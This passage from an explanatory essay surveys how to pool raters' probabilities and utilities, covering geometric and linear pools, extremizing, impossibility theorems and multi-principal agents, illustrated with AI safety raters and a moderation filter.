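The geometric pool depends on how finely the developer divides the states. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example with two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. One thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain, and the other thinks the reverse. If the states are "rain" and "no rain", the geometric pool keeps the chance of no rain at 50%. If they are "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", that chance rises to just over 51%, although both forecasters still put it at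 50%.

Averaging can also make events dependent when everyone believes they are independent. Suppose Elif and Frank agree that two answers are unrelated, but Elif gives each a 90% chance of being harmful and Frank gives each 10%. Elif then gives an 81% chance that both are harmful and Frank gives 1%, which average to 41%. Each answer has a pooled chance of 50%, so if they were independent the chance of both being harmful would be 25%. Under the linear pool, learning that one answer is harmful raises the chance for the other from 50% to 82%.

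The geometric pool gives 25% here. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists the general property that if the variables that make up the states are independent in everyone's distribution, they are also independent in the pooled one. Dietrich and List's condition is stricter because it covers any two events, including ones that are independent only by numerical coincidence. They doubt that a pool should have to preserve that kind of independence.

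### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

Suppose a safety report then comes out that is four times as likely if the advice is dangerous as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds by four. Elif's odds rise to 36 to 1 (97.3%) and Frank's to 4 to 1 (80%).

| | Raters update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.886 | 0.903 |
| Geometric | 0.923 | 0.923 |
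| Multiplicative | 0.993 | 0.973 |

The geometric pool gives odds of 12 to 1 either way, because multiplying both raters' odds by four also multiplies their geometric mean by four. The multiplicative pool counts the report twice if both raters read it before their odds are combined.

With the linear pool, whoever controls the report's timing can change the result. A developer who hides answers scoring above 0.9 would hide this one only if the report came out after pooling.

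Requiring agreement with Bayes' rule nearly singles out the geometric pool. Dietrich and List note that other pools also meet this condition and preserve unanimous opinions, because the weights can vary in certain ways with the opinions. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) rules out these other pools by also requiring that small changes in opinion have small effects. This result is part of a theorem that also covers utilities. His proof needs at least three states, because with two, learning an event either settles the question or gives no information about it.

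Elkin and Pettigrew defend the linear pool with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's reply that whoever gave the evidence a higher probability has shown better judgement and should gain weight. Suppose the report has a probability of 0.8 of appearing if the advice is dangerous and 0.2 if not. Elif then gave it a probability of 0.74 of appearing, and Frank gave it 0.5. If their weights change in that ratio, from 50–50 to about 60–40, the linear pool of their updated opinions is 0.903, the same result as pooling their opinions first and then updating.

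This works, but the developer has to remember what each rater predicted. Dietrich points out that weights based only on people's current opinions can't restore agreement with Bayes' rule, unless one person gets all the weight.

Another option is to keep the whole set of opinions, here 50% and 90%, instead of choosing a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew show that this meets suitably extended versions of all their conditions. But one extreme rater can stretch the set from 1% to 99%, and a developer still has to decide whether to show the answer.

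### Shared and private evidence

The right pool depends on what the raters know. If Elif and Frank have read the same studies and interpret them differently, Dietrich and List recommend the geometric pool. Multiplying would count the same studies twice. The error grows quickly with the number of raters. If ten people read the same study and each conclude that the chance is 70%, the multiplicative pool gives 99.98%.

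If each rater has separate evidence, averaging their probabilities gives too moderate a result. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure. The doctor should probably become more confident, but any average falls below 97%.

When people have private evidence, the multiplicative pool has to correct for what everyone knew at the start, so that it counts this shared knowledge only once. Suppose Elif and Frank both know that 10% of such answers are dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. Frank's evidence must then be quite alarming, since it multiplied his odds by nine to reach 50%. Elif's evidence multiplied her odds by 81. Combining both pieces of evidence gives odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. To make this correction in the formula, P₀ must be proportional to 1/p(s)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the shared starting probability.

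Most groups of raters have both shared and private information. They share guidelines and general knowledge, but one rater may know about a particular drug. Dietrich and List say that such cases need more complicated pools, and that the multiplicative pool also fails if people's private evidence is correlated.

### Pushing pooled forecasts towards 0 or 1

Forecasters often handle partly private evidence by *extremizing*, or moving the pooled probability away from 50%. One method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. The geometric mean of Elif and Frank's odds is 3 to 1, and squaring it gives 9 to 1, the same as the multiplicative pool without a correction for the starting probability. For n equally weighted raters, a power of 1 suits fully shared evidence and a power of n suits fully private evidence.

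*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a similar average, that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt if forecasters have different amounts of information. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute a second reason to push to Baron and colleagues. The probability scale is compressed at its ends, so someone who is nearly certain has little room to err towards 100% and a lot of room to err towards the middle.

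Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of rain in Phoenix, where everyone may agree that it rains on 10% of days. If two forecasters with separate evidence each say 30%, both have seen signs of rain, and their combined evidence supports a forecast of 62%. Squaring the pooled odds would instead lower the forecast to 16%.

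### What averaging guarantees

The *Brier score* measures error as the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the advice is dangerous, Elif scores 0.01 and Frank 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the linear pool's 70% scores 0.09. If the advice is safe, their average is 0.53 and the pool scores 0.49. Either way, the linear pool beats a randomly chosen rater by 0.04 on average. Elkin and Pettigrew prove that only the equally weighted linear pool always beats a random rater by this measure. The geometric pool's 75% would score 0.56 if the advice were safe, which is worse than the raters' average of 0.53.

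The geometric pool has the same advantage under the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It beats a random rater by 0.11 whether the advice is dangerous or safe. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that every score that rewards honest forecasts has its own pool with the largest guaranteed advantage over a random expert, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) recounts. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so it suits a developer who thinks a confident mistake about a dangerous answer is far worse than a hesitant one.

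### Evidence from forecasting

These guarantees compare a pool with a typical rater, who may not be very good. Douven cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which the crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster was often modest. Simple methods are still hard to beat. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* quotes a 1993 conclusion by Winkler and Poses that simple averages do about as well as more elaborate methods, or better. In human forecasting tournaments, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of 30 forecasts generally did better than the mean. Keeping only the 20 or 10 most promising forecasters often improved the mean, but less often the median.

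Combining AI forecasts brings similar gains. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the average of ten forecasts from an AI system was far more accurate than one picked at random. The system matched elite human forecasters after another AI agent resolved disagreements between the forecasts and a formula fitted to past results then stretched or shifted the odds.

The way a developer records failed answers can matter as much as the choice of pooling method. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs an AI system five times per question and records a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs each give 95%, the failed run lowers the arithmetic mean by about nine percentage points and the log-odds mean by about four. Recording a human rater's skipped question as 50% would be the same mistake, and a developer could avoid it by leaving that rater out of the average for that question.

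### Weights from past accuracy

If some questions have known answers, a developer can give more weight to raters who got them right. Douven collected forecasts from 15 language models on 254 questions from a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events. He fitted weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The weighted forecasts beat every individual model and the mean, median and geometric pool of the models' forecasts. Combining the forecasts with a neural network did no better than using a simple weighted formula.

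His results also show how past accuracy can mislead. On the original set of questions, large commercial models seemed 35.8% better than small ones, but on the newer questions the gap was 8.9%. Some models had probably seen the answers to the older questions in training. Past accuracy can also overstate how good human raters are, if the test questions leak or are easier than the real work.

Peng and colleagues tested 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, with more than 1,000 shared questions in each. In 11 groups, a weighted combination of two weaker forecasters equalled or beat the strongest one, and in all 16 it came within 5% of the strongest one's Brier score. Each group had about 70 pairs to choose from, so some of this success may be luck. Adding more forecasters didn't consistently help.

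Forecasting questions eventually have answers, but developers seldom learn whether a chatbot's advice put anyone in hospital. Forecasting studies are therefore most useful when experts can check a sample of the raters' judgements. Developers should also weight raters by accuracy only on factual questions, not on questions where raters represent the public.

### When most raters share a bias

When the correct answers aren't known, developers can estimate each rater's reliability from how often that rater agrees with the others. This works if raters' mistakes are independent, but if most raters make the same mistake, the method scores them as more reliable than the raters who were right.

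Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study evaluators who are mostly sycophantic, meaning that they reward agreeable behaviour whether or not it is right. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and occasionally checks a rating against a known fact. If evaluator m gives a rating of y and the correct value is z, the algorithm updates the weight to

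$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{-\eta\,|y - z|}$$

and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The constant η sets how fast trust changes.

Suppose eight of ten raters are biased and miss the correct value by 0.4 on average, while the other two miss by 0.1. With η = 0.5, each check cuts the biased group's weight relative to the accurate group's by about 14%. The biased group starts with 80% of the weight, loses its majority after ten checks and has about 1% after 40.

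Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method with simulated evaluators. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava. Four fifths of the evaluators gave a high reward for a worthless "candy" square and played down the danger of the lava. Agents that learned from the mean or median rating failed, while those trained with the new method ignored the majority and learned to avoid the lava. In a separate test, a standard method based on agreement among evaluators worked well when 20% of them were biased but failed once most were. The new method still worked when 80% were biased, though no method can recover the truth when every evaluator is biased and no other source is available.

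In the grid test, the algorithm checked ratings of the lava, not the candy, and it succeeded because the same evaluators happened to be wrong about both. Real raters may be careful about drug doses and still flatter users about politics. Checks on doses would then give the flatterers more weight, so developers need checks on the kinds of question where they suspect bias. Ghasemi and Crowley consider the method's reliance on fixed, hand-written checks its main limitation.

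### Raters who misreport their beliefs

People who want the same outcome can still have a reason to lie about probabilities. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a group that pools its members' beliefs and invests shared money based on the result. Suppose a developer splits a safety budget between two fixes, one useful only if the medical advice is dangerous and the other only if it is safe. The first fix gets a share equal to the linear pool's probability of danger. Elif and Frank both want the money well spent, and both have logarithmic utility, so each extra dollar spent on a fix helps less than the last.

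Elif thinks the first fix should get 90%, but honest reports would give it 70%. If she reports 100%, the pooled probability rises to 75%. Frank thinks 50% is right, so he then reports 0%, which lowers it to 50%. Elif can't go any higher, so they stop there. The developer sees two extreme reports and a pooled probability of 50%, even though neither rater holds an extreme view.

Chambers and colleagues prove that this result equals the price in a *parimutuel* market, the system used at racetracks, where winners share all the money bet. In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proposed it as a way to combine beliefs. Each person gets the same stake, and an outcome's probability is its share of the money bet. Elif would bet everything on "dangerous" at any price below 90%. Frank would bet against her at any price above 50%, so the price settles at 50%.

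For a yes-or-no question with n people, the parimutuel price is the median of their n true beliefs and the n − 1 evenly spaced values 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. This can give one person great influence over the price when a harm is rare. If 99 raters put the chance of harm at 0.1% and one puts it at 0.5%, the price is 0.5%.

With more than two outcomes, the price can also be worse for everyone. Suppose one person gives three outcomes probabilities of ½, ½ and 0, and another gives them 0, ½ and ½. The parimutuel price is ⅓ for each outcome, but in the shared-investment problem both people would prefer ¼, ½ and ¼, the average of their beliefs.

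The ordinary median is a better defence for yes-or-no questions because exaggerating has no effect, as with the median of tastes. Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any comparable rule exists for three or more outcomes. The median also gives little weight to strong evidence that only one rater has. If one rater in a hundred knows that the manufacturer has recalled one of the medicines, the median will barely move unless that rater tells the others before they report.

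## Combining values and probabilities when people differ on both

Elif and Frank disagreed only about how dangerous the medical advice was, so a developer could pool their probabilities and act on the result. Ana and Ben want opposite things from the moderation filter and also disagree about what it will probably do. Each is 90% sure that it will mostly remove the other side's posts, so each expects a gain of 0.4 and approves of the filter.

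Suppose the platform's owner averages their probabilities and their utilities separately.

| What happens | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Average utility | Average probability, if the filter goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter mostly removes Ben's side | +1 | −5 | −2 | 50% |
| Filter mostly removes Ana's side | −5 | +1 | −2 | 50% |
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

On these figures the filter has an expected value of −2, so the owner would reject a proposal that both users support. A different pooled probability wouldn't change this, because the average utility is −2 whichever side the filter falls on. Weighting their utilities differently wouldn't change it either, because at even odds Ana and Ben would each expect to lose 2.

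### Spurious unanimity

Howard Raiffa described this conflict in 1968 for a panel of experts. Averaging the experts' utilities and probabilities separately can favor one option even when every expert prefers another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) retells his example and adds a duel between two gentlemen, whose utilities match those for the filter: 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for dying. Each man is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer to fight.

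The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because it exists only where differences in values and beliefs cancel out. Ana approves of the filter only if she thinks the chance that it falls on Ben's side is above 5/6, or about 83%. Ben approves only if he thinks that chance is below 1/6. At least one of them would therefore oppose the filter after learning the correct probability.

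This doesn't mean the owner must reject it. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not cite the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

The diagnosis also depends on knowing what people believe. Suppose Ana instead thinks the odds are even, but values the good result at 1.8 and the bad one at −1. Her expected utility from the filter is still 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.4, so she approves of it just as before. If Ben's case mirrors hers, the average utility is 0.4 whichever side the filter falls on, and the owner should go ahead. Dietrich notes that if utilities can depend on the state of the world, a person's beliefs can no longer be inferred from their choices. Some economists conclude that spurious unanimity is not a meaningful idea and keep the full Pareto principle. An owner who asks about outcomes and odds separately has better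 evidence than choices alone provide, if people answer honestly.

### The impossibility theorems

No other way of averaging removes the conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They proved that if the group also adopts any belief its members all share, and its decisions always satisfy the Pareto principle, then it must take its beliefs from a single member.

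A rule that doesn't separate beliefs from values does no better. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, required the collective, like each individual, to maximise *subjective expected utility*, which is expected utility calculated from one's own beliefs. If people's beliefs and utilities are diverse enough, only dictatorial rules satisfy weak versions of the Pareto principle, and no rule satisfies the strict version.

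Mongin's restatement in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* separates diversity of beliefs from diversity of utilities. Beliefs are diverse enough if nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of other people's. Utilities are diverse enough if, for each person, there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. The table gives the consequences of weak Pareto.

| What is diverse | What the collective must copy from one person |
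|---|---|
| Beliefs only | Utilities |
| Utilities only | Beliefs |
| Both | Utilities and beliefs |

The first row is harmless if everyone wants the same thing, as Elif and Frank do. Their collective has their shared utilities and can pool their beliefs. The third row describes Ana and Ben.

An extra option in the filter example shows why. Suppose the owner can give Ana a badge that only she cares about. One plan gives her the badge if the filter would fall on Ben's side, and another uses a random draw that gives her an 80% chance of getting it. Ana prefers the first plan because she is 90% sure it would get her the badge, and Ben is indifferent. Under strict Pareto the collective must also prefer the first plan, so it must assign a probability above 80% to the filter falling on Ben's side. Repeating the argument with draws at other odds forces this probability to be exactly 90%. But a badge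 that only Ben cares about forces the same probability to be 10%, which is a contradiction.

Weaker versions of the Pareto principle allow the collective to be indifferent about Ben's badge. The collective can then use Ana's 90% probability consistently, but only by giving Ben's utilities no weight.

Harsanyi's weighted sum fails here for a related reason. The collective could add Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, each based on that person's own beliefs. Ana's utilities would then count nine times as much as Ben's if the filter falls on his side, and one ninth as much if it falls on hers. If both wanted the same badge equally, the collective would prefer to give it to Ana in the first case and to Ben in the second, and no single utility function ranks the outcomes both ways.

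Mongin considers letting the collective's utilities depend on the state. The sum of individuals' expected utilities then satisfies every version of the Pareto principle, but the collective's preferences no longer determine what it believes. Agents that evaluate each person's utilities with that person's own beliefs have the same limitation. Mongin also tries a stricter theory, which infers beliefs from what someone would prefer if their probabilities were different. Under this theory one person must again be a dictator, but only in states where tastes are diverse enough. In his holiday example, one traveller cares whether they go rock climbing or canoeing, and the other cares whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather neither cares about these choices, so the result applies only to good weather.

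Allowing people to depart from expected utility doesn't remove the impossibility either. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) examines a much wider class of preferences and finds that it remains unless everyone maximises subjective expected utility with the same beliefs.

The Pareto principle favors the filter, but dominance favors having no filter, because with equal weights no filter is better in both states. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, require the collective to follow the two principles only where they agree. Their rule combines a weighted sum of people's own expected utilities with the expected utility of a collective that has its own beliefs. If the first part has a share λ and the second uses the averages for Ana and Ben, the filter is worth 0.4λ − 2(1 − λ), so the owner would approve it only if λ is above 5/6.

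### Unanimity where people agree on the odds

Gilboa and colleagues still require the collective to maximise subjective expected utility, but they weaken the Pareto principle. Their *restricted Pareto* condition applies only to lotteries, which are options whose odds everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective must be too. The condition doesn't apply to the filter, because Ana and Ben disagree about the odds.

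Let p₁ to pₙ be the individuals' beliefs and u₁ to uₙ their utility functions. The theorem states that restricted Pareto holds exactly when the collective's belief and utility function have the form

$$p_0 = v_1p_1 + \dots + v_np_n, \qquad u_0 = a_1u_1 + \dots + a_nu_n + b$$

where the belief weights v add up to 1. A person's weight can differ between beliefs and utilities. The theorem doesn't rule out negative weights, but stronger Pareto conditions do. It assumes that any event can be divided into less likely ones, as happens when a state includes the result of an endless series of coin tosses.

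The result for beliefs is surprising, because the condition concerns only options on whose odds people already agree. The proof has four steps.

1. Since events are finely divisible, a theorem of the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees that everyone agrees on the probabilities of some events, and that these can take any value. Such events supply ordinary lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem makes the collective utility a weighted sum.
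2. Suppose Ana and Ben both give an event a 50% chance, but the collective gives it 55%. One option yields a good outcome if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and a second option does the reverse. Ana and Ben are indifferent between the options, but the collective isn't, which violates restricted Pareto. The collective must therefore say 50%.
3. Suppose Ana gives events E and F a 90% chance each and Ben gives each 10%, while the collective gives E 50% and F 40%. The chance that F doesn't happen is then 10% for Ana, 90% for Ben and 60% for the collective. Averaging these figures with those for E gives 50%, 50% and 55%. By Lyapunov's theorem some event has exactly these probabilities, which the second step ruled out. The collective's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the individuals' probabilities for it.
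4. Lyapunov's theorem also implies that averaging the individuals' probabilities for two events must average the collective's. The collective's probability is therefore a linear function of theirs.

If all the weights lie between 0 and 1, this rule approves the filter only when one person has more than 11/12 of the weight on both beliefs and utilities, which is close to dictatorship.

The theorem considers one fixed set of preferences, so the weights could change whenever someone's preferences did. Brandl fixes the weights by comparing different sets of preferences. His main axiom concerns a person who starts out indifferent about everything, then comes to prefer one of two options between which the collective was indifferent. If she assigns the same probabilities to their outcomes as the collective did, the collective should now share her preference. Together with his version of the independence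 axiom for redundant options and milder axioms including anonymity, this leads to weighting beliefs equally and adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

The theorem needs at least three people and four outcomes, but the owner can still apply the rule to Ana and Ben. On the 0-to-1 scale, each values the filter at 1 if it hits the other side and 0 if it hits their own, and values having no filter at 5/6. Their values for the filter add up to 1 whichever side it hits, and their values for having no filter add up to 1.67, so the rule rejects the filter.

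Without anonymity, Brandl's axioms allow each person to have one weight for beliefs and another for utilities. A developer could then give a pharmacist most of the say over whether advice is dangerous and an ordinary share over which answers are good. Under the equal-weight rule, however, anyone who is indifferent between all the options is also left out of the average of beliefs. An expert with no preference therefore has no influence, even though someone with a trivial preference counts in full. This happens because Brandl's rule uses only preferences, and a person's beliefs can't be inferred from indifference. A developer who asks for probabilities directly can include the expert.

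### Evidence that changes the decision

Dietrich uses a version of the duel to show that the timing of evidence can reverse a group's decision under linear pooling. The first man values winning at 1 and losing at −5. The second, who is reckless, values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Averaging the two men's values, the duel is worth 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The second man wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

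| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.10 to him |
| Second man's beliefs | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.85 to him |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.75 |
| Geometric pool | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% | −0.74 |

Both men then learn that there is no better weapon. If the group applies Bayes' rule to its linear pool, the first man's chance of winning becomes 83% and the duel is worth +0.08, so the group should favour it. If each man updates first and the group averages the results, the chance is 72% and the duel is worth −0.19. The geometric pool gives 80% and +0.01 whether the group pools or updates first.

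Dietrich proves that this extends to the whole combination of beliefs and utilities. He requires the collective to follow Bayes' rule and to respond smoothly to small changes in preferences. His Pareto condition is very weak, because it applies only when everyone has the same beliefs about everything. If people's utilities stay fixed and there are at least three states, the only rules that meet these conditions add utilities with fixed weights and combine beliefs with a geometric pool. For Ana and Ben, the pool gives even odds and the filter is again worth −2.

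He weakens the Pareto principle this far because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone is confident that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think the government's advisers predicted harm and are right, while others think the advisers denied it and are wrong. Their shared preference for remaining in the EU then depends on a belief they hold for conflicting reasons.

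The geometric pool can override a probability on which everyone agrees, as it did for the two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. Both would be indifferent between a prize for rain and the same prize for dry weather, but the collective would prefer the prize for dry weather, which violates restricted Pareto. Dietrich conjectures that a rule can satisfy both restricted Pareto and his own conditions only by adopting one person's beliefs.

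### When private evidence produces agreement

A collective should sometimes override a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose a patient's test result has four possible explanations. Three of them, A, B and C, are harmless and have a 30% chance each, while D is dangerous and has a 10% chance. Elif's evidence rules out B and C, and Frank's rules out A and C. Each is left with D and one harmless explanation that is three times as likely, so both put the chance that the result is harmless at 75%. Restricted Pareto then requires the collective to adopt 75% too, even though Elif's and Frank's combined evidence rules out every explanation except D.

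Pivato and Tchouante (2024) give an example with the same proportions in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. They credit the objection to Mongin and Pivato (2020), who call the problem *complementary ignorance*. They add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply restricted Pareto already knows enough to combine this evidence.

The geometric pool gets the example right if the developer asks about all four explanations. It multiplies probabilities, so any explanation that either person rules out gets zero, and only D is left. If the developer asks only whether the result is harmless, both people say 75%, and the pool also gives 75%.

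Pivato and Tchouante go further and argue that one theorem shouldn't settle both beliefs and utilities, because what the collective should believe depends on evidence, while how it should weigh people's interests is an ethical question. To settle only the ethical question, they apply the Pareto principle just to events on which people with very different beliefs must nearly agree. For example, people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but almost everyone would put the chance that its tenth decimal digit is a 7 at about one in ten. People agree more closely about later digits, and ordinary evidence about the weather hardly changes this agreement. Their Pareto condition concerns what people prefer in the limit, as agreement becomes complete.

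The paper proves that the collective satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights. The proof requires that everyone rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way. The theorem doesn't restrict the collective's beliefs, so a developer can add utilities and then choose whichever pool suits the raters' evidence. The choice of pool doesn't affect the filter's value, which is −2 at any odds when the weights are equal.

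A second theorem deals with beliefs. It applies the Pareto principle to options with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way, and again yields a weighted average of beliefs. Elif and Frank would both rather bet that the test result is harmless than that it is dangerous, so applying the second condition to them repeats the mistake. Developers can accept the first theorem without the second.

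### Unanimity that a shared belief could support

Restricted Pareto doesn't apply to many sensible agreements, because people rarely agree on the odds exactly. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a condition that covers more cases. A change meets it if everyone affected prefers the change and if some single belief, which nobody has to hold, would lead them all to prefer it.

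In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She is 90% sure it will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he offers to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would expect to gain from the deal at any chance of success from 30% to 90%, so it counts as an improvement under *no-betting Pareto*.

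In another example, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on next year's oil price. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it will be above $100 a barrel, and he thinks the chance is one third. If they agreed on the probability, whatever it was, they would not both want this bet.

The filter resembles the oil bet, and the owner can tell this without asking about probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every possible set of weights on the people affected, their weighted total utility is higher with the change than without it in at least one state. The filter fails this test with equal weights, because average utility in both states is −2 with the filter and 0 without it.

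Some economists would also require the shared belief to lie within the range of people's actual beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reply that if any one person may be wrong, all of them may be, so their condition allows a shared belief outside that range. It also does not protect against complementary ignorance. For example, if Elif and Frank both wanted to treat the test result as harmless, their shared 75% estimate could support that choice.

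No-betting Pareto also doesn't rank every pair of options. It supports neither adopting nor rejecting the filter, and it gives no ranking if anyone affected objects. A developer could use it to check unanimous decisions, but would need another method to train a model.

### Sets of beliefs

The impossibility theorems assume that everyone has precise probabilities. Ana might instead find every probability from 70% to 95% plausible. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, she judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability in that range. Otherwise she withholds judgement.

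Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if utilities are diverse, the full Pareto principle requires the utility function of a collective of this kind to be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The collective's set of beliefs must also lie within the overlap of the sets of everyone with a positive weight. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) restates the result. If Ana's set is 70% to 95% and Ben's is 5% to 30%, there is no overlap, and the collective has to give one of them zero weight.

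If the sets are 40% to 95% and 5% to 60%, the collective can respect both people by using probabilities between 40% and 60%. But with these sets, Ana no longer approves of the filter, because at 40% she would expect to lose 2.6. Whenever the sets overlap, a belief that everyone finds plausible supports any unanimous preference, so this kind of spurious unanimity disappears.

Danan and colleagues also studied *common-taste Pareto*, which applies only to options whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. The collective still adds utilities, but it can use any set of beliefs within the range that the individuals' beliefs span. For Ana and Ben's original beliefs, that range is 10% to 90%. With equal weights on utilities, the filter is worth −2 at every probability in the range.

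People who withhold judgement can also appear to agree. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, a reform gives Ann a utility of 30 in one state and −70 in the other, while Bob's utilities are the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for each state. Ann's expected gain from the reform is 10 at one end of this range, and Bob's is 10 at the other end. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, even though their average utility from the reform is −20 in both states.

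They prove that a collective that always shares such reluctance can usually count only one person's utilities, even when everyone has the same set of beliefs. The exception is a group whose members share a single precise belief. Ann and Bob's reluctance is spurious because they rely on different probabilities from the same set.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others. A function c(p) is 0 for the beliefs that a person finds most plausible and higher for the rest. The person judges option f at least as good as g if, for every belief p,

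$$E_p[u(f)] + c(p) \ge E_p[u(g)]$$

where E_p is the expected value under p. A less plausible belief has a higher c(p), so it can block the judgement only if it makes f look much worse than g.

Under the full Pareto principle, the collective's function must satisfy c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i, where aᵢ is the weight on that person's utility. A belief can therefore be most plausible for the collective only if it is most plausible for everyone with a positive weight. If Ana finds 50% most plausible and Ben finds 51% most plausible, the collective must give one of them zero weight, even if each considers the other's figure almost as plausible as their own.

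The proof resembles the argument about badges. If the inequality failed for Ana, there would be an option affecting only her that she judged at least as good as a certain alternative. Everyone else would be indifferent, but the collective would not accept her judgement.

The preferences in this model can be intransitive, which some people would not accept in a collective decision. Nakamura shows that requiring the collective to be transitive doesn't remove the problem. Raters will hardly ever have exactly the same most plausible belief, so replacing single probabilities with ranges is a weak defence of the full Pareto principle.

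### What each rule does with the filter

The table uses Ana's and Ben's original beliefs and gives equal weight to their utilities, except where one person decides.

| Rule | What it gives up | Verdict on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One person's beliefs and utilities | Everyone else's influence | Approve (0.4) |
| Each person's own expected utility, averaged | A single collective belief | Approve (0.4) |
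| Mixture of own expected utilities and a collective's | Parts of both the Pareto principle and dominance | Approve only if the first part has more than 5/6 of the weight |
| Averaged utilities, linear pool | Pareto where people disagree on the odds, and consistency with Bayes' rule | Reject (−2) |
| 0-to-1 utilities, equally weighted linear pool | The same, along with Arrow's independence condition | Reject (1 against 1.67) |
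| Averaged utilities, geometric pool | Pareto wherever people's beliefs differ at all | Reject (−2) |
| Averaged utilities, any pool | Pareto except on events that almost everyone judges alike | Reject (−2) |
| No-betting Pareto | A complete ranking | No verdict |
| Sets of beliefs, full Pareto | A complete ranking, and one person's influence if the sets don't overlap | Approve (0.4), ignoring either Ana or Ben |
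| Sets of beliefs, common-taste Pareto | A complete ranking, and Pareto where tastes differ | Reject (−2) |

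## Agents that use each person's own beliefs

If the platform's owner averages the expected utilities that Ana and Ben calculate from their own beliefs, the filter scores 0.4 and both users get what they asked for. The owner makes that decision once, but an AI agent that works for several principals makes many decisions, and its observations along the way may fit one principal's beliefs better than another's. Critch and Russell (2017) extend Harsanyi's theorem to this case in *Servant of Many Masters*. They prove that when principals have different beliefs, the policies that serve them best shift weight towards whoever predicted the agent's observations more accurately.

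### One policy and two models of the world

Suppose two principals, Alice and Bob, want an agent, such as a robot, a company or an AI system, to act for both of them. Before it starts, they choose its policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of observations and actions. The agent remembers its whole history.

Alice and Bob each have a model of the agent's task. A model contains the possible states of the world, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, the chance of each observation in each state, and a utility function over the whole sequence of states. The two models must have the same actions, observations and number of time steps, so that any policy makes sense in both, but everything else can differ.

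A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering the other's. Each principal's expected utility is calculated using that principal's own probabilities. Critch and Russell assume that the principals, Alice and Bob, know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Their results also hold for more than two principals.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

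In their example, a robot is about to see a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or cut it in half. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always split | 20 | 20 |
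| All to Alice if red, split if green | 29 | 18 |
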